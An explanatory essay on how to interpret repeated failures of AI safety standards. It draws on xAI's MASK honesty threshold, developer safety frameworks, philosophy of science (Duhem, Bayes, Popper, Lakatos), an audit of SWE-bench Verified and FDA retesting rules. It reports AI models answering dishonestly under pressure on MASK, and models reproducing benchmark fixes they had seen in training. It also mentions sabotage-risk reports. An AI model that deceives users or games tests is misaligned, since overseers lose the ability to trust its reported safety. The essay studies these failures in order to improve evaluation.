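# What to do when AI systems repeatedly fail a safety standard: changing the system, the standard or the reading of the evidence

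## What does it mean for AI systems to keep failing a safety standard?

Companies that build the large AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants test them for dangerous behaviour before release. For some tests, a developer or a regulator states in advance what a model must or must not do, and a model that falls short has failed a safety standard. Sometimes several versions in a row fail the same standard. The developer, who wrote the standard and also wants to sell the model, is at present usually the one who decides whether the fault lies in the models, the standard or the test.

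### Aim, criterion, threshold and test

A safety standard aims to keep risk at a level that people are prepared to accept. Older industries often express that level as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. US aviation guidance allows no more than one failure per billion flight-hours of the kind that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

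Engineers can't fly a new aircraft for a billion hours before letting passengers board, so they turn the aim of safety into something they can check. A safety criterion is a stated condition that a system must meet before anyone may train it further, use it or release it. The threshold is the value at which the criterion counts as met or failed. The criterion and threshold together make up the standard, and the test is the procedure that produces the value to compare with the threshold.

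xAI (2025), the company that makes the Grok models, published a risk management framework in August 2025 that contains all four. One aim was to lower the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The criterion was honesty, and the threshold was a dishonesty rate below one in two. The test was MASK, a public set of 1,000 questions. MASK puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, draws out in a separate conversation what the model gives as its belief, and compares the two answers. A lie is an answer that contradicts a belief the model states consistently.

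Any link in this chain can be weak while the others hold. xAI did not derive the one-in-two figure from an estimate of harm. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, criticizes a different link, arguing that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", the danger that a capable system pursues goals its makers never intended. If that is right, a model could pass MASK without advancing xAI's aim, or fail it without adding much danger. xAI's other numerical limit is more closely tied to its aim, because it requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and those answers are what xAI wants to prevent.

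AI developers rarely state their aims as probabilities of harm. They mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stricter safeguards once a system reaches them. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a system, such as filters, monitoring, restricted access or security for the model's weights, the files that hold what it has learned. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability is only a stand-in for risk, because the risk also depends on who is trying to do harm and under what conditions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accept the stand-in for practical reasons. They argue that stating directly how much risk is too much would be more principled, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably enough to decide by it. They advise developers to state the acceptable risk anyway, use it to help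 set the capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds. If a developer doesn't state the acceptable risk, it is hard to tell how much extra danger a narrow miss represents or whether a looser threshold would still serve the aim.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes its safety thresholds and what will happen when a model reaches them. The first appeared in September 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, nine contained conditions for halting a release, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Zhu (2026) collected every public version of these documents for *Silent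 Revision* and still found twelve developers. Some large developers had published no framework, including Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies.

Frameworks typically use if-then rules, which require the developer to have a particular safeguard in place if a model shows a particular capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once tests reveal that ability, the developer introduces stronger security, controls on release and real-time monitoring.

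OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have strong security and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. The Critical threshold covers, among other things, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

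Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the law is starting to require them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for measurable risk levels. The frameworks are still thin by the standards of older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

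Vagueness matters because a model can only clearly fail a threshold that somebody can check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that many thresholds are hard to compare or audit, so a company can defend a fast release while claiming much the same commitments as its competitors. Companies can also remove numbers from their thresholds over time. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020–2024. Zhu found that a later version kept the acceleration criterion but dropped the factor of two and the dates.

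### Two kinds of failure

A system can miss a required score. xAI's framework is dated 20 August 2025, and six days later xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported that a new coding model had answered 71.9% of the MASK questions dishonestly, against a limit of 50%. The model was already available to customers. In September, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported a second miss, a dishonesty rate of 63% with reasoning switched off. When reasoning was on, meaning that the model worked through a problem before answering, the rate was 47%, just inside the limit.

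A system can also fail by reaching a capability threshold before the required safeguards exist, though reaching the threshold is not itself a failure. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a near miss. The company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra, and it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

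These failures call for different repairs. Dishonesty is a defect that a developer can try to train out of a model. Skill in virology has many legitimate uses, and the developer usually needs to add safeguards around it. An unfair honesty test makes an honest model look dishonest, whereas a weak capability test makes a dangerous model look harmless because it doesn't bring out what the model can do. A missed score is also a definite number, but developers often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a condition that Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, calls a "zone of ambiguity".

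### Four responses

Suppose a developer requires a model to give harmful help on fewer than 1% of 1,000 test requests, and five successive versions give it on 5.1%, 3.4%, 6.0%, 4.2% and 3.0%. Bad luck can't plausibly explain even the lowest of these rates. If the requests are independent, a model with a true rate of 1% would give 30 or more harmful answers less than once in a million runs of the test.

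The developer can withhold the system and sell none of the five versions. Users would then lose whatever good the model would have done them, so the developer should check that the danger is real outside the test. A chemist might read the 30 bad answers from the latest version and find that a beginner could follow them. If so, and if nothing less drastic lowers the rate of bad answers, the case for waiting is strong.

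It can change the system, by retraining it, putting a filter in front of it or limiting who may use it. Say a sixth version then scores 0.7%. That counts for a good deal if the developer tested it on fresh requests. It counts for much less if the old requests had found their way into the training data, because a model can learn one set of questions without becoming safer in general. Changes can also work only in part. xAI found that a short instruction to answer truthfully lowered Grok 4 Fast's dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning on, but only from 63% to 54% with reasoning off, still over the limit. (The card is inconsistent about whether the released model carried such an instruction.)

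Relaxing the standard means raising the limit, say from 1% to 5%, so the latest version passes unchanged. The five scores alone are poor support for this, because they suggest that 1% is hard to reach, not that it is stricter than safety requires. Evidence about harm would be better support. For example, the developer might have chosen 1% on the guess that most people who received a harmful answer could act on it, and later trials with novices might have shown that hardly any could.

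The remaining response is reinterpretation, in which the developer keeps both the 1% limit and the model but denies that the result counts as a failure. For example, the automatic grader may have marked an answer as harmful whenever it named a toxic chemical, even one found in any school textbook. The developer could then give all 1,000 answers to outside experts who don't know which verdict it hopes for. If they find eight harmful answers where the grader found 30, the real score is 0.8% and the model met the standard. The experts need to read all 1,000 because a grader that marks harmless answers as harmful may also have missed harmful ones.

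xAI reinterpreted the result for Grok Code Fast 1. The 71.9% did not "pose serious concerns", the company wrote, because the model was meant for coding and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. That might be true, and figures on actual use could support it. The card contains only the expectation. It also contains a remark that cuts the other way, that customers can use the model for general chat, which was xAI's stated reason for running the usual tests in the first place.

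### Why repetition matters

A single failure is normal, since tests exist to catch bad versions and a developer would learn very little from a test that every model passed. After five failures in a row, there are more possible explanations, and the scores alone fit all of them. Each of the models may be unsafe. The method used to build them may be at fault, and if all five came from the same data and training recipe, a sixth made the same way will probably fail too. The test may be failing safe models. Or the standard may be stricter than anyone can currently meet.

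Repeated failure also affects the people who read the scores. A developer with five failed models has a stronger motive to find fault with the test than a developer with one, but it also has five times as many answers in which to find a real fault. Because the motive and the evidence grow together, it is hard to know whether to believe the developer when it says the test was wrong.

The later history of xAI's honesty limit is a good example. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 27%, against 43% for the older Grok 4, but on "a modified version" of MASK. xAI did not explain the modification or say whether the older figure came from the same version, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall is due to the model. In June 2026, as Zhu documents, xAI replaced the numerical limit in its framework with general wording about judging whether each risk is acceptable,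 without publishing an account of the change. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* then reported a rate of 0.67% on a regraded MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. xAI now describes the figure as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

There is a decent argument for the regrading. A model playing a character deceives nobody if everyone can see that it is playing, so a test that counts its answers as lies needs correcting. xAI could check how far this excuses the earlier failures by regrading the old answers of Grok Code Fast 1. If the 71.9% fell to a few percent, the original failure was mostly the fault of the test. xAI did not list a regraded figure beside the new one. Even if the regrading is fully justified, it doesn't explain why the limit is missing, since a corrected test can also have a pass mark.

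Zhu traced 306 changes to existing commitments in seven developers' frameworks and found that 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. (Language models did much of the coding, and no other person checked it independently.) This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of revisions, though a weak one in any single case, because developers who had begun with unworkable promises would make the same kinds of changes. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, but others do. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described several companies' retreat from their pledges to pause as a "moving goalpost", while Anthropic, one of those companies, presents its own revision as a turn to "more realistic" commitments.

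The central difficulty is that a revised standard can look the same whether the developer found a real mistake in the old one or got tired of failing it. In either case, the developer can publish the same new limit with the same paragraph of explanation.

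## What does a run of failures show?

A developer can't tell from five failing scores alone why its models failed. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. He argued that a physicist never tests one claim by itself, because deriving a prediction from a theory requires further assumptions about instruments, conditions and calculations. If the prediction fails, the experiment shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (Duhem, quoted in Mayo 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*).

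Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) give an example in an article on the statistics that prosecutors used against a Dutch nurse, who was later acquitted. Physics predicts that water boils at 100°C at sea level, but a thermometer in boiling water reads 120°C. The physics might be wrong, or the thermometer might be faulty. "The thermometer works" is an auxiliary assumption, meaning something other than the claim being tested that must be true for the result to be evidence about that claim. The failed prediction is evidence against the physics only if there is independent evidence that the thermometer works.

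Astronomers have met this problem twice, as Reynolds (2018) recounts in *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem*. The two failures looked much the same at first but had opposite outcomes. In the early 19th century, Uranus did not move as Newton's law of gravitation predicted. The law was fine, but astronomers had wrongly assumed that they knew of all the planets, and the missing one was Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so astronomers looked for another hidden planet, which they named Vulcan. They never found it, because this time the law was at fault, and Einstein's theory replaced it.

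In 1951 the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine extended the point from physics to all human knowledge. He argued that people can hold on to any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs. A developer could therefore go on believing that its models are safe after any number of failures without contradicting itself, but it would need good reasons for the changes it had to make to its other beliefs.

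### What a safety test takes for granted

Take the test from the earlier example, which a model passes if it gives harmful help on fewer than 1% of 1,000 requests. The result bears on the model's safety only if a number of other things are true:

- The requests resemble what people who mean harm would ask, and a harmful answer would be of real use to them.
- The grader can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one.
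- The testers ran the model as customers will get it, with the same filters, instructions and settings. (Grok 4 Fast met xAI's honesty limit with reasoning on and missed it with reasoning off.)
- The model did not see the requests during training.
- The model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.
- The testers tried as hard to get harmful help out of the model as a determined user would.

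The last assumption has failed in practice. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had run some capability tests without basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

A developer that blames a failure on the test has to find a flaw that makes safe models fail, such as a grader that is too strict. Other flaws don't excuse the failure. If the testers didn't try hard enough, or if the model had learned from its training data to refuse these particular requests, the model is probably worse than its score. The same flaws can affect a test that the model passes, though developers have less reason to look for them then.

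### Dividing the blame

Some philosophers think we can use probability theory to work out how much blame each assumption deserves. They use Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. You start with each explanation's prior, the probability it seemed to have before the evidence came in. You multiply each prior by the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true. Then you rescale the results to add up to 100%, which gives the new probabilities, or posteriors.

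The philosopher Jon Dorling applied the rule to a 19th-century puzzle about the moon in 1979, and repeated the calculation in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). Newton's theory gave the wrong figure for the moon's gradual acceleration if tidal friction and similar influences were assumed to be negligible. Dorling supposed that an astronomer of the time was 90% sure of the theory and 60% sure that friction was negligible. He also judged that only about 2% of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted by how seriously astronomers took them, would produce such an effect without friction. The observed motion was therefore 50 times as likely if friction mattered as if friction was negligible and Newton was wrong.

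| | Prior | Relative chance of the observed motion | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton right, friction negligible | 54% | 0 | 0% |
| Newton right, friction matters | 36% | 50 | 89.7% |
| Newton wrong, friction negligible | 6% | 1 | 0.3% |
| Newton wrong, friction matters | 4% | 50 | 10.0% |

Confidence in Newton's theory hardly moves, from 90% to 89.7%, while confidence that friction is negligible falls from 60% to 0.3%. Dorling at first attributed much of this difference to the astronomer's greater initial trust in Newton, but later found that this trust mattered much less than he had supposed. An astronomer who began 60% sure of Newton and 90% sure that friction was negligible would end at 56% and 6.7%. Confidence in Newton held up mainly because hardly any rival theory could explain the moon's motion either.

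Howson and Urbach applied the same method in 1989 to the chemist William Prout's 1815 suggestion that the other elements are made of hydrogen. If so, their atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's, but chemists measured chlorine at 35.83. *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter on the Bayesian approach, reports that in this calculation the chlorine result lowers confidence in Prout's idea only from 90% to 87.8%, but lowers confidence that the measurements were accurate enough from 60% to 7.3%. If chemists began only 70% sure of Prout's idea, their confidence in it falls to 65% and their confidence in the measurements to 21%. Howson and Urbach concluded that it was rational for Prout to keep his idea and blame the measurements.

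But better measurements did not bring chlorine's atomic weight to a whole number; it is 35.45. According to the Linda Hall Library, the explanation came with the discovery of isotopes in the early 20th century. Chlorine is a mixture of atoms of different weights. Bayes's theorem can only divide probability among explanations that somebody has thought of, and the calculation did not include the assumption that turned out to be false, that all chlorine atoms weigh the same.

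Mayo makes a more basic objection, that the method reproduces a judgement without justifying it. If you swap the probabilities assigned to the theory and the auxiliary assumption, the blame moves to the theory, and the calculation gives no basis for choosing between the two assignments. Duhem's problem of where to place the blame therefore becomes the problem of justifying the probabilities.

The objection has particular force for AI safety tests, because they lack the feature that protected Newton. The rival to "this model is safe" is "this model is unsafe", which explains a failed safety test very well. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that a valid test fails every unsafe model and a broken test fails everything. A developer starts out 90% sure that its model is safe and 60% sure that the test is valid. After one failure, it should be 78% sure that the model is safe and 13% sure that the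 test is valid. A critic who starts with the opposite figures, 60% for the model and 90% for the test, should end with the opposite conclusion, 13% for the model and 78% for the test. Neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic. (Dorling himself warned that his result would not carry over to most of the social sciences, where it is easy to find plausible rival theories that predict the awkward result.)

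Mayo would instead ask whether the auxiliary assumption has passed a severe test, roughly one that it would probably have failed if it were false. If it hasn't, a failure doesn't yet count against the main claim, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false either. There may not be enough information to tell what is at fault. On this view, the possibility that the test is broken gives a developer at most a reason to suspend judgement. The developer needs positive evidence of a fault before concluding that the test is broken.

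### Ten failures in a row

Bayes's theorem can help work out what a run of failures could show, even if nobody agrees on the prior probabilities. Suppose ten systems in a row fail a test, and there are three possible explanations. The first, with a prior probability of 45%, is that the test is valid and current methods produce only unsafe systems. Each system then has a 95% chance of failing, since even a good test passes the occasional unsafe system. The second, also at 45%, is that the test is valid, half of the systems are safe, and each has a 50% chance of failing. The third, at 10%, is that the test is broken and fails 95% of systems whether or not they are safe.

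| | Before testing | After 1 failure | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid test, only unsafe systems | 45% | 57% | 79% | 82% |
| Valid test, half the systems safe | 45% | 30% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Broken test | 10% | 13% | 18% | 18% |

The run all but rules out the idea that half of the systems are safe, because ten failures would then be about as likely as ten heads in a row. It doesn't help in choosing between the other two explanations, that all the systems are unsafe or that the test is broken. The first was 4.5 times as likely as the second before testing began, and it is still 4.5 times as likely after ten failures, as it would be after a hundred. The run therefore doesn't support a developer who argues that the test must be wrong because everything fails it, or a critic who argues that so many failures prove the test right.

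This depends on a broken test failing systems at the same rate as a valid test fails unsafe ones. If the broken test failed everything, each new failure would slightly lower the odds that the test is valid. After ten failures, the odds would still be 2.7 to 1 that the test was valid and all the systems were unsafe, and it would take 30 failures to make them even. The details of the scores may be more informative than the number of failures. If models with more safety training reliably score better, for example, the scores at least depend on something the developer changed.

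Dorling describes a case from physics in which repetition was equally unhelpful. Richard Holt built an apparatus to look for correlations that quantum theory predicts and a family of rival theories rules out. He did not find them. John Clauser examined the apparatus, found nothing wrong with it, ran it again and got the same result. But an apparatus too insensitive to detect the correlations would have given that result every time. Dorling estimates that Holt, who started 80% confident in the apparatus, should have been only 69% confident after his own result, even though he had hoped for it. Clauser then built a somewhat different apparatus and found the correlations. By Dorling's estimate, confidence in Holt's apparatus should then have dropped to about 7%.

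### Positive controls

To find out whether a test is broken, you need a case on which a valid test and a broken one would probably give different results. A positive control is designed for this purpose. Testers take a case already known to be good and run it through the test to check that it is possible to pass.

In the example above, suppose the testers also run the test on a control, a system they know is safe. A valid test passes the control 95% of the time and a broken test passes it 5% of the time. If the control fails, the probability that the test is broken rises from 18% to 81%. If it passes, the probability drops to about 1%. The testers therefore learn more about whether the test is broken from one control than from any number of further failures by systems whose safety is unknown. If a second known-safe system also failed, the probability of a broken test would rise to about 99%,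 assuming the two results were independent.

The difficulty is finding a system that everyone agrees is safe. A program that refuses every request would be a poor control for a test of harmful answers, because it would pass even if the grader marked every real answer as harmful. A better control for the grader might be a set of answers that experienced chemists wrote for students and that other chemists checked. If the grader marks 3% of those answers as harmful, a useful model cannot meet a 1% limit. This control checks only the grader, not whether the requests resemble real misuse.

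Tests for dangerous abilities need the opposite check, on people or systems known to have the ability. If expert virologists score badly on a virology test, a low score is only weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

### An audit that found the test at fault

Testers can also examine a test's questions one at a time, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. This is a capability benchmark, so failing a problem means that a model could not solve it, not that the model did anything dangerous. The benchmark still matters for safety because OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, and *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presents the set as an adaptation for that purpose.

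Each problem comes from a real fault or request in an open-source project. The model receives the description and the existing code and writes a change, and hidden tests check whether it works. Because an earlier version of the benchmark sometimes rejected correct solutions, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems in 2024 and kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems.

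*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the audit, which covered 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team checked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In about a third of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the description left open. One set of tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so a working solution that used any other name crashed. In almost a fifth of the 138, the tests checked for things that the description did not ask for. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three faults.

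This evidence is much stronger than the stalled scores. Weak models or broken tests could explain stalled scores, but only broken tests would fail programs that do what the description asks. The benchmark's built-in check could not have revealed the problem, because the hidden tests came from the same contribution as the original human fix, which was therefore almost guaranteed to pass them. A positive control has to be a good case that the test was not built around.

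The audit also found that scores were too high on some problems, as well as too low on others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning contained the setting's name and details of the software version that introduced it. When OpenAI probed three models from different companies, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, which means that they had been trained on some of the material.

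The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set. The share could be higher, because the engineers reviewed only problems that a model often failed. Auditors who review failures can find tests that are too strict, but they will mostly miss tests that are too lenient. When tests measure a dangerous capability, overly strict ones are a safety problem too, because they make a model look less capable than it is.

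OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which turned out to have similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they accept incomplete work. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Even a careful audit that shows one test is broken is no evidence that its replacement works. The rules for setting results aside determine what a developer may do with an old result after finding such a fault.

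### Results that neither pass nor fail

A test can work as intended and still not settle how risky a model is. Biology is now in this "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic says its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model is low. But passing those tests isn't enough to show that the risk is high, because answering biology questions is different from helping somebody make a weapon.

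Anthropic looked for better evidence and supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. One problem is that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Slow trials can therefore show that current models are dangerous, but hardly ever that they are safe. If an old model gave people dangerous help, a stronger successor with the same safeguards probably would too, but if the old model gave no such help, that is little evidence that the successor won't.

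A similar problem has appeared with AI research. Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to set out the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". In addition to these assessments, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

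The wording of a threshold can add to the doubt. A later version of Anthropic's policy described AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of AI progress or only the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall rate. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double that rate, since progress also depends on things like computing power, so a model might have crossed the threshold on one reading but not the other.

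### The burden of proof

When the evidence is this unclear, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If the developer must add safeguards unless it can show that the chance is below 5%, it has to add them, but if it must add them only once someone shows that the chance is above 95%, it doesn't have to.

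Anthropic's experience in biology illustrates both rules. Inside the company, the burden was on showing that a model was safe. Anthropic could not show this, so it introduced the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that reaching the threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act, but persuading them required showing danger, and the same uncertainty left Anthropic with what it calls a weak case. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic treated the threshold as not crossed despite its doubts, so it produced the sabotage report to keep a separate promise, not to follow the rule for models that had crossed it.

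Where the burden of proof should lie depends partly on how much harm each mistake would do. If safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million, they are worth having whenever the chance of needing them is above one in 20. This favours precaution when the harm is very large and the safeguards are cheap. Anthropic says that it could introduce its stricter safeguards at reasonable cost. The case for precaution is weaker when the required response is something like halting development. As models improve, developers may be unable to rule out that a new model has crossed the threshold in nearly every case. The threshold would then no longer help anyone decide which models need the drastic response.

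It also matters who can resolve the doubt. This is usually the developer, which has the models, the test records and the money for trials. In the earlier example, ten failures leave an 82% chance that the test is valid and an 18% chance that it is broken. If the developer has to show that the test is broken before it can sell the system, it has a good reason to look for a known-safe system and run it as a control. If a regulator instead has to be 95% sure that the test is valid before it can block the sale, 82% isn't enough and the sale goes ahead. The developer would then have nothing to gain from running the control, because if the known-safe system passed, the regulator would have the evidence it needs to block the sale.

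## When may a failing result be set aside?

A failing result can be wrong. A dirty flask can make a good batch of medicine fail a test, and a careless grader can make a safe AI model fail one. But a company whose product fails can nearly always find a reason to dismiss the result, and a false reason may be as convincing as a true one. Philosophers of science have long argued over how to tell the two apart, and American drug regulators have written rules for doing so.

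### Popper and Lakatos on rescuing a theory

Duhem had shown that a scientist can always blame a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption. Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, worried that scientists would use this freedom to protect their theories. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he proposed that scientists may change an auxiliary assumption to save a theory only if the change makes the theory and its assumptions, taken together, easier to refute, even when the change fits the facts well.

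The astronomers who blamed an unknown planet for the odd motion of Uranus followed this rule. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet had to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune within one degree of the spot. If Le Verrier had blamed an influence that no instrument could detect, his calculations might have worked equally well, but nobody could have found out if he was wrong. Astronomers could test the idea of Vulcan too, and they looked for the planet and didn't find it. An excuse can therefore satisfy Popper's rule and still be false, as long as people have a way to discover that it is.

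The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that the changes scientists make to a theory in response to awkward results should be judged as a series, not one at a time. He called the series progressive if the new versions predict things that the old ones didn't and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the changes only account for results that were already known. Buchholz and Raidl explain in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) that Lakatos accepted an added assumption if it increased what the theory could explain, and rejected it if it was "a mere reinterpretation" that removed a contradiction by changing the meaning of words.

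Lakatos imagined an astronomer who finds a planet straying from its predicted path. The astronomer proposes an unseen second planet, but no telescope finds it. He says a cloud of dust is hiding it, so his colleagues send up a satellite, which finds no cloud. He then says a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Anyone can check each of these excuses, and each check goes against him, but the problem becomes obvious only when the excuses are considered together.

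A developer can make predictions of this kind. If its grader flags any mention of a toxic chemical, as in the earlier example, outside chemists should find far fewer harmful answers than the grader did, and the grader should also flag pages from a school textbook. Both predictions could fail, but if they come true, the developer has learned something about its test and has good reason to correct the score. If they fail and the developer starts to find fault with the chemists, it is explaining away the evidence, as Lakatos's astronomer did.

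Lakatos's critics, above all his friend Paul Feyerabend, complained that he set no time limit. A series of changes that looks hopeless today may start to succeed in 20 years. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli saved the law of conservation of energy by supposing that an unseen particle carried off the energy missing from certain radioactive decays. He feared that nobody would ever detect it, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines did so only in 1956.

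This is a serious objection to using Lakatos's test to tell physicists what to work on, but it matters less for safety. Pauli's particle put nobody in danger while physicists waited for evidence. A developer that releases a failed model based on an unconfirmed excuse puts its users at risk in the meantime. It can investigate the excuse for as long as it likes if it treats the failure as real until it has evidence that the excuse is correct.

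### Monster-barring

People sometimes save a claim from a counterexample by ruling that the case was never within the claim's scope. Lakatos studied this move in *Proofs and Refutations*, an imaginary classroom discussion published as a series of articles in 1963–64. The pupils discuss Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

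One pupil then produces a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A classmate replies that this object is a monster, not a polyhedron, and offers a definition that excludes it. Someone else joins two triangular pyramids along one edge, which gives 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, and the classmate changes his definition again. Lakatos called this "monster-barring". The formula survives every counterexample, but people learn less from it each time, because "polyhedron" is coming to mean "whatever obeys the formula".

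The class also finds a better way to limit the formula. A well-known proof of it begins by removing one face of the solid and stretching the rest out flat. This works for an ordinary cube but not for the hollow one, whose inner and outer surfaces aren't connected. The pupils can therefore restrict the formula to solids for which this step works. They now have a reason to exclude the hollow cube, and they can check whether a new solid qualifies before they count its corners.

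Developers sometimes argue that a failing result should be set aside because the safety test doesn't apply to that kind of model. They may be right, since a test built for chatbots could give meaningless results for a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins. To show that they aren't excluding a model just because it failed, they should say which assumption behind the test is false for this kind of model. They should also state the exclusion precisely enough that an outsider could apply it to the next model without seeing its score.

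### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins doubted that evidence alone could settle whether a test is good. His main example, in *Changing Order* (1985), was the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other groups built similar bars and found nothing. Physicists needed to know whether there were waves of that strength to detect before they could judge whether a detector worked, but they needed a working detector to find out. Collins called this circle the "experimenters' regress". He argued that scientists escape it partly through social means, such as judgements about who is competent.

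Honesty tests for AI can be circular in the same way. A good test is one that honest models pass, but people may have no way to identify honest models without a good test.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied in the 1990s that physicists had broken the circle by calibration. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and showed that the detectors registered them. They also found mistakes in Weber's work that anyone could recognise without an opinion on gravitational waves. For instance, he had reported matching signals from his own detector and another laboratory's, but the two sets of records used different time zones, so the signals he had matched were about four hours apart. Collins answered that calibration also relies on an assumption, that an artificial pulse resembles a real wave, which Weber could and did deny.

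Franklin's answer is more useful for tests of AI, since testers usually have other checks. For example, they can train a model to lie about certain facts and see whether the honesty test detects the lies. Collins's worry still applies to a lesser extent, because a lie deliberately trained into a model may differ from one it picked up by accident, but this is a specific question that testers can investigate.

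### How drug makers handle a failed test

Drug makers in the United States test each batch of medicine before they sell it. A typical specification requires tablets to contain between 90% and 110% of the labeled dose. If a batch tests at 88%, the batch may be bad or the laboratory may have made a mistake. The company loses money if it discards the batch.

In the early 1990s the US government took Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker, to court over its manufacturing and testing. The government complained, among other things, that Barr retested failing samples and released batches based on the passing results. Judge Alfred Wolin ruled in 1993 that a company must investigate a failing result and can't keep retesting indefinitely, a practice regulators call "testing into compliance". He didn't rule that a company must reject a batch after every failure.

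The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, later set out a procedure in its guidance on out-of-specification results, issued in 2006 and revised in 2022. Before anyone discards the test solutions, the analyst and a supervisor look for a cause in the laboratory, such as a wrong dilution or a faulty instrument. If they find and document one, they can invalidate the result and repeat the test, but a suspicion that something went wrong isn't enough.

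If they find no such cause, the company has to investigate how it made the batch. It may also retest the original sample, preferably with a different analyst, but its written procedures must set the maximum number of retests in advance, and it can't raise that number in response to the results.

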